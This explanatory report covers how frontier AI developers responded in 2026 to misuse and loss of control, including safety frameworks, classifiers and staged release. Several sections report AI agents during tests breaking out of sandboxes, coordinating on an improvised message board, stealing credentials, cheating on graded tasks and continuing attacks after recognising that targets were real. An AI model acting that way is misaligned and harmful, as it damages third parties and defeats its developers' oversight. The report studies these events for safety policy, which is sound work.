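# Early action by frontier AI developers against misuse and loss of control

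## Misuse, loss of control and what counts as acting early

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet trained. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind. In 2026 the heads of these companies argued publicly that their models could cause a catastrophe, and they proposed steps to prevent one. The proposals address the danger that people will use the models to do serious harm and the danger that the models will act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. A company can take some of these steps alone, for example by delaying the training of its next model or restricting who may use the current one. Other steps need an agreement between rivals or a law.

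### How companies make and use a frontier model

Work on a language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network, which predicts what comes next at each point, and the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network after each error. These numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model.

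The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a program. A grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The grader measures only what its designers thought to check. A model may therefore learn to get round safety restrictions if doing so raises its score, as Business Standard has explained. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it is an old problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

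An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. During training and testing, developers often run agents in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from the outside world.

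Developers add safeguards before releasing a model to customers. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies describe their safety work, OpenAI mentions further training towards human preferences, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and monitoring of the finished product. But developers test models and use them in their own research and programming well before release, and some models never leave the company. This internal use is extensive. Business Standard cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Testers also tend to run models with fewer safeguards than the public product has, because they want to know the most a model can do.

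### Two dangers that call for different measures

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the two as separate risks, alongside economic disruption. His essay set off much of the autumn's debate.

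In a case of misuse, the model may work exactly as designed, and the harm comes from how someone uses it. Developers therefore check who their users are, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures help little when the user is blameless or the model is running in a company test with no user. To guard against loss of control, a developer needs to train the model to stay within its assigned task, run it in a sandbox it can't escape, monitor the model's own behavior, and give someone the authority to switch it off.

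### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard problems in computer intrusion, and agents that could not solve their problems had searched other people's systems for the answers. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

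The agents were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board, divided up the work and shared what they found. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and according to OpenAI those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the board. Some agents withdrew, writing in their chains of thought that the activity was plainly unethical. The others ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also got into four accounts on four other services. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's grader did not check for what they were trying to fake. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, though it had not finished checking for effects on customers when it published. Amodei,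 whose company competes with OpenAI, wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thought a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, a forecast of far greater harm than the damage in July.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which it published on 30 July, describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's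 data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials it then collected. The third, an internal research model, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

The Australian case happened before the July intrusion but came to light last. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Infobae's *Australia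 obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes the health data as aggregate figures without personal information, and OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. The delay in reporting the breach did more political damage than the loss of the data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't write to the responsible agency until 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there saw the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also entered other Australian government sites, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had used a German wiki to post tips on cheating in tests.

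### Where the distinction is hard to apply

An agent given a harmless task might break into a database to complete it, and the Medicare breach was close to this. Nobody intended harm, so it was not misuse. It meets half of the definition of loss of control, since the agent acted against its developer's intentions. Whether people were unable to stop it is less clear. OpenAI could have ended the run at any moment if anyone had been watching, and in July it did begin shutting down its tests once an alarm sounded. But in practice, people cannot stop an agent that finishes its work weeks before anyone looks. "Partial loss of control" seems a fair description. OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot" and treated full loss of control as something more capable models could cause.

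If a user with a criminal purpose sends an agent against one company and it attacks ten more on its own, the attack on the chosen target is misuse and the other ten are loss of control. Refusing the request would prevent every attack, while a working limit on the agent's reach would prevent only the other ten. Anthropic's tests fall somewhere between these cases, because the instructions called for an attack and put no limits on where to search. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' fit with human intentions. The company has an interest in that interpretation, which fits the research model that stopped better than it fits Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

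Mixed cases of this kind also show that measures against misuse and loss of control overlap. A filter that blocks an intrusion requested by a criminal customer can also block one that a model attempts without being asked. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the ExploitGym test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did.

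Theft is the other hard case. If outsiders copy a model's weights, its developer has lost control of it in the everyday sense, because it cannot refuse them service, monitor what they do or switch the model off. But if the model does what the thieves tell it to, this is misuse, because the harmful purpose is theirs. The developer's usual measures against misuse fail only because they depend on the developer running the model, so it has to secure the weights before they are stolen. The same security could also stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside computer, which would be loss of control. Anthropic reported that none of its models had done this. A stolen model that began to act against the thieves' wishes as well as its developer's would also be a case of loss of control, and the people best able to correct it would no longer have access to it.

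### Acting before, after a near miss, and after harm

Early action is a measure that a company takes before the harm it addresses occurs. The same measure can therefore be early for one harm and late for another. A company may act before any warning sign, after a near miss, or only after harm has occurred, in which case the measure is repair.

Strictly speaking, no company decision prompted by the summer's events can count as action before any warning sign. The closest is OpenAI's rule for Astra, the model it was preparing to release in August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra-class models because they might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI had said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming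 release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. The company therefore based the wider rule on what Astra might be able to do, although it wrote the rule with the July intrusion still in mind.

The near miss came on 4 July, when heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service at OpenAI. The next day the security team opened an incident. It blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board, and by 11 July they had breached Hugging Face. The security team had acted early relative to that breach, but it failed to prevent it because it repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been doing with it. Another team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May,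 but the people in charge on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but it tuned those monitors with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would have performed.

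Two weeks earlier, on 5 July, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and nobody at the company knew. The later incident looked like a near miss to people inside the company, but the company's testing had already caused harm. A developer that does not look for harm will tend to think it is acting early even when harm has already occurred.

OpenAI added safeguards after the Medicare breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, compared with about a month between discovery and notice for the Medicare breach. His comparison covers only the speed of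 notification, and the agent in New South Wales still got into the database. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that staff can now stop a training run when a model goes online in a way it should not. If they do so before the model reaches someone else's system, the safeguards will count as early action against the next breach.

### The measures proposed

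By the end of November, the proposals ranged from company practice to legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, describes an open letter on cyberattacks that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in August. The letter called for restricted access, asking developers to secure their models and provide access to them responsibly. For containment, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for security practices like those of the nuclear and biological sectors. Amodei proposed a delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next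 one. By then, OpenAI had already paused some training and Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Amodei and the Australian parliamentary committee also want outside evaluators working inside the companies, while Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, suggested that developers test one another's models. The leading developers signed the Accord, a voluntary agreement, at the White House on 29 September, but Amodei has since asked for a law that would let the government block training runs and releases. Microsoft's Brad Smith and Mustafa Suleyman have called for regulation too. Albanese's government plans to legislate in 2027, and Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, reports that the bill would include compulsory incident reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties.

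## Capability thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Altman and Brockman's proposal that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each capability threshold builds on an existing practice. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents within a year. These safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

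The core of a safety framework is a promise that if a model has a specified capability, the company will have specified safeguards in place before it takes a further step, such as more training, internal use or release to customers. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the company will install reliable filters against such requests before selling access. Such promises let developers continue their work while a danger is still hypothetical. People who expect the danger to arrive at different times can also agree on them in advance.

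Amodei compared the scheme to biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, he explained the danger behind one threshold by saying that tens of thousands of people might currently have the skill to do great harm with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An unprotected model, he said, could raise that number to tens of millions.

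### From risk domain to missing safeguard

A company first chooses its risk domains, the kinds of catastrophe it will look for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has no cyberattack threshold and leaves risks outside its list to the company's usage rules and other research. Three weeks after that version took effect, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models.

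The company defines at least one threshold within each domain. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its model assessments. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Both definitions require judgement, about how much help is "significant" for CB-1 and about when a model can replace a specialist for CB-2.

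Testers can't let novices try to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. They also try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Anthropic (2026), in its running log of changes to the policy, admits that some of its 2024 tests omitted basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers. The company also finished one round of tests three days late. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, which is plausible for the models of that time, but weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. More generally, Amodei conceded at the Council on Foreign Relations that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people have used it.

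Partly for this reason, companies now rely less on fixed test scores and more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning but is a poor check on whether Claude is deceiving its developer.

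Once a model crosses a threshold, certain safeguards are required. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections: automated filters on dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security for the model weights. For CB-2, it promises to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends more than this for the industry as a whole, including security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

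The companies make the final decisions themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety and security, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states only that these bodies "may" review and oversee the company's decisions.

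The hardest case is a model that crosses a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model at the High level without adequate safeguards. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight, including Meta's. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, assigns responsibility for following the policy and provides for updates, but METR does not list it among those that set conditions for halting development, cover elicitation or address the frequency of testing.

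| Framework | Risk domains | Thresholds | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | CB-1 and CB-2; ability to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe; replacement of research staff or doubled AI progress | Release and some internal use, through risk reports; a duty to delay training only in certain competitive situations |
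| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each domain | High: release and, for cyberattacks, large-scale internal use. Critical: development as well |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical capability levels, plus tracked levels in some domains | Testing throughout a model's life; safety review before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |

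Google DeepMind was late to extend its framework to internal use. It announced the change in September 2025, arguing that a model able to speed up AI research can be dangerous before any customer has access to it (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 added the tracked levels and stricter security. The analysis in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but criticises the thin section on governance and the company's continued reliance on its own judgement.

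None of the three companies appears to have issued a new edition of its framework between September and late November, though practice has changed. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use, and another before release. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 19 October, Anthropic revised its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that accompanies its policy. The company also plans a further policy on the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That would fill a gap, because a threshold governs what happens when a model reaches a certain capability, not how quickly the next model arrives.

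### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI rates a model High for cyberattacks if it removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is rated Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

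On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a launch as High in the cyberattack domain. It did so as a precaution, without firm proof that the model met the definition. Because of the designation, OpenAI added training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and checks on users who wanted the most advanced functions. Cyberattacks are the only domain in which a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 edition.

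Those extra safeguards are required before large-scale internal use, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in a test, which usually comes earlier. So OpenAI could have met every condition its framework attached to a High rating and still caused the breach. The new reviews and monitoring during the research stage address this weakness.

Based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI had to act before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes stronger security for its research systems,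 wider monitoring of the chain of thought and more work on alignment. Constantin put the overhead of the monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. OpenAI also paused part of its training.

On 1 September OpenAI formally designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, just under seven months after the first High designation. It began releasing the model within days but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group. The Critical rating imposed conditions on the release but did not prevent it, because the framework allows a Critical model to be released if the company judges its safeguards sufficient.

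OpenAI discovered Astra's possible Critical capability by testing the model after training it to that point, so some of the development that should have had Critical safeguards was over before anyone knew they were needed. To avoid this, a developer would have to predict a model's capabilities before training it or apply the safeguards well below the threshold. The research prototype behind the July intrusion may also have met the Critical definition, weeks before OpenAI said that any model might. That depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target and whether the attack was new in kind, and experts could reasonably disagree on both.

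Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model therefore needed the ASL-3 protections but not the wider coverage that Anthropic plans for CB-2. OpenAI had acted because it could not rule out the Critical level, whereas Anthropic concluded that its model fell short of the higher level. A model might speed up an expert weapons team considerably and still not reach CB-2, because the definition depends on whether the model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic had rewritten that definition in May to match the threat it had in mind more closely, so the finding does not show whether the model would have reached CB-2 under the old wording.

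### The company as author and examiner

The main objection to safety frameworks is that the same company sets the threshold, measures the model against it and can amend the framework. A developer under commercial pressure may prefer a test that its new model passes. This matters even if the developer is honest, since most of these decisions require judgement and the people making them want to release the model.

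Whether a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version in force at the time, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and it adjusted this threshold again in April and July.

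Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

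Under the July revision, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools and the tools bring it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed on the basis of speed, even though its models would be doing much of the work of building their successors. The company reasons that steady progress gives no strong ground for expecting the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. That is a fair argument about acceleration, but the same threshold also determines when Anthropic must obtain outside review of a heavily redacted risk report and when its remaining promises to delay development apply, so under the narrower definition those duties apply in fewer cases.

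An earlier amendment changed the safeguard instead of the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. This made the standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic first had to apply it, later that month. The company argued that theft by insiders contributed little to the relevant dangers, because a way round the model's filters would give far more people access to its weapons knowledge.

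Anthropic's framework has some checks. The company publishes its amendments with reasons, and the board must approve changes after consulting the trust. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, so an assessor could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step without asking whether its conclusion about a model was right. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, doubts that risk reports can avoid this problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he values the disclosures in them but argues that any developer could game such a report if it chose to.

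Some governments now require large developers to publish a framework, so some companies have written separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says that it includes practices beyond what the law demands. A company can withdraw these additional practices more easily than those the law requires.

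### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

The clearest test of this objection came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. The previous edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 removed that general requirement.

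Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also said that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

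The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic has no duty to delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, although it clarified in April that it may still choose to.

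Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

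Critics replied that people had acted on that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but argued that the company had still broken promises that others relied on. He expected this to make agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach, because a rival has less reason to trust the next promise. In the second part, he treated the new document as a plan that Anthropic may change, and no longer as a set of commitments.

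Anthropic's argument about competition is strongest against a long pause. A delay of a few weeks would harm a leading company's position much less, and the original policy referred to temporary pauses. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge because it predicted that situation, before the pledge had ever forced it to stop.

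Anthropic has since slowed down by choice. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the postponement. These decisions show that Anthropic will accept some delay without a rule that requires it, but they give outsiders no way to predict when it will do so again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Zvi objected that Amodei had not explained how Anthropic would find this out. The old policy would have required a pause if a model reached the next level before its safeguards were ready.

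## Measures against misuse

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to keep people from using the dangerous capability while still selling access to the model's other capabilities. No single safeguard does this reliably, so companies use several in a row. A harmful request that gets past one may then fail at the next.

### From opening an account to losing it

The developer first decides who may use the model. It can limit access to chosen organisations or exclude whole groups of customers. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic turned away firms controlled from China. Exclusion stops every harmful request from the people it covers, including requests that nobody thought to train the model to refuse. But it also stops their harmless requests, and it does nothing about approved customers who mean harm.

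These rules work only if the company knows who its customers are. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

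Stricter identity checks are possible for a smaller group of customers. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who join Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work, and requires them to attest to how they will use the models. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. But an identity check does not reveal what a customer intends, and it fails if someone else gains access to the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's AI access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

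The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests from people who have access. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying, and a company's own tests can include only the kinds of attack its staff know about.

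Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers separately from the main model and block any that look dangerous. The cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5 looks for requests about planning an attack, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or avoiding a target's defences, according to The Hacker News' *US orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's internal activity. A classifier can catch a request that the model would wrongly have answered, but it has little information about who is asking.

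Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary usually unlocks little of use to an attacker. Anthropic gave Fable a much larger margin than any earlier model, accepting that the extra refusals would frustrate ordinary users. Blocked requests now go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. At first, some of the safeguards operated without users being told, but Anthropic changed this within two days of the launch (*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, 2026).

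The June suspension followed a failure at this layer. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming work. The 99 per cent figure applies only to this one method, which Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

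The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score low on added capability, since weaker models gave the same results, so a suspension of nearly three weeks looks excessive on that scale.

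Monitoring an account over time can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, although by then the user may already have the answers. Anthropic's investigators follow up alerts from automated tools, staff and outside partners, and try to establish what the user was doing and who is responsible. They then ban the accounts involved and pass on their findings to improve the safeguards, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and monitors those users across conversations. Monitoring requires records, so customers lose some privacy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that Fable came with compulsory data retention.

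Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a banned user may open another account or go to another company. Reporting misuse to the authorities can lead to an arrest or a warning to the victims, and safeguards inside the model can't do either. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so outsiders can't tell how often it decides not to.

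### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a small group access to a model's most dangerous functions and widens access later. The argument for staged release is strongest in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models could turn a newly announced software flaw into a working exploit in hours or even minutes, which had previously taken weeks. Organisations that are slow to install patches lose most of their protection if everyone gets such a model on the same day. Giving defenders access first lets them find and fix some of the flaws before attackers can use the model.

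Anthropic followed this reasoning with Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially offered to only a few selected organisations. Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. On 9 June it released the next generation as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Fable offers attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. That is true only as long as the safeguards hold, because a jailbreak that defeated all of them would give the public most of what the Glasswing partners have. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak at the end of June.

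OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with looser safeguards for work such as analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity and is meant for authorised work on finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced both tiers on 10 August.

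Access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions was narrower. OpenAI said on 1 September that Daybreak Blue members would get them after the first small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them. The public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but it blocked the creation of exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports. By the end of November, OpenAI had these rules for its main models:

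| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
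| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Most Blue members were therefore still waiting for Astra's advanced functions three months after OpenAI said they would get them. OpenAI had given no date, so it had not broken a promise, but defenders could not have planned around the announcement.

Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of what he thought more capable models needed (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). "Recently" leaves open whether the pause began in November or earlier. The pause is a separate decision from the six-week postponement of pretraining. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*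 distinguishes the two, though CyberScoop's summary conflates them.

The pause does not affect models already on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in the months before, including updates to Fable and Mythos. The pause is still a clear case of early action, because Anthropic gave up sales over a safeguard that was too weak and not because anyone had misused the new models. Anthropic itself found that the classifiers did not meet the standard, and outsiders cannot easily check how far short they fell.

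### How much misuse the safeguards prevent

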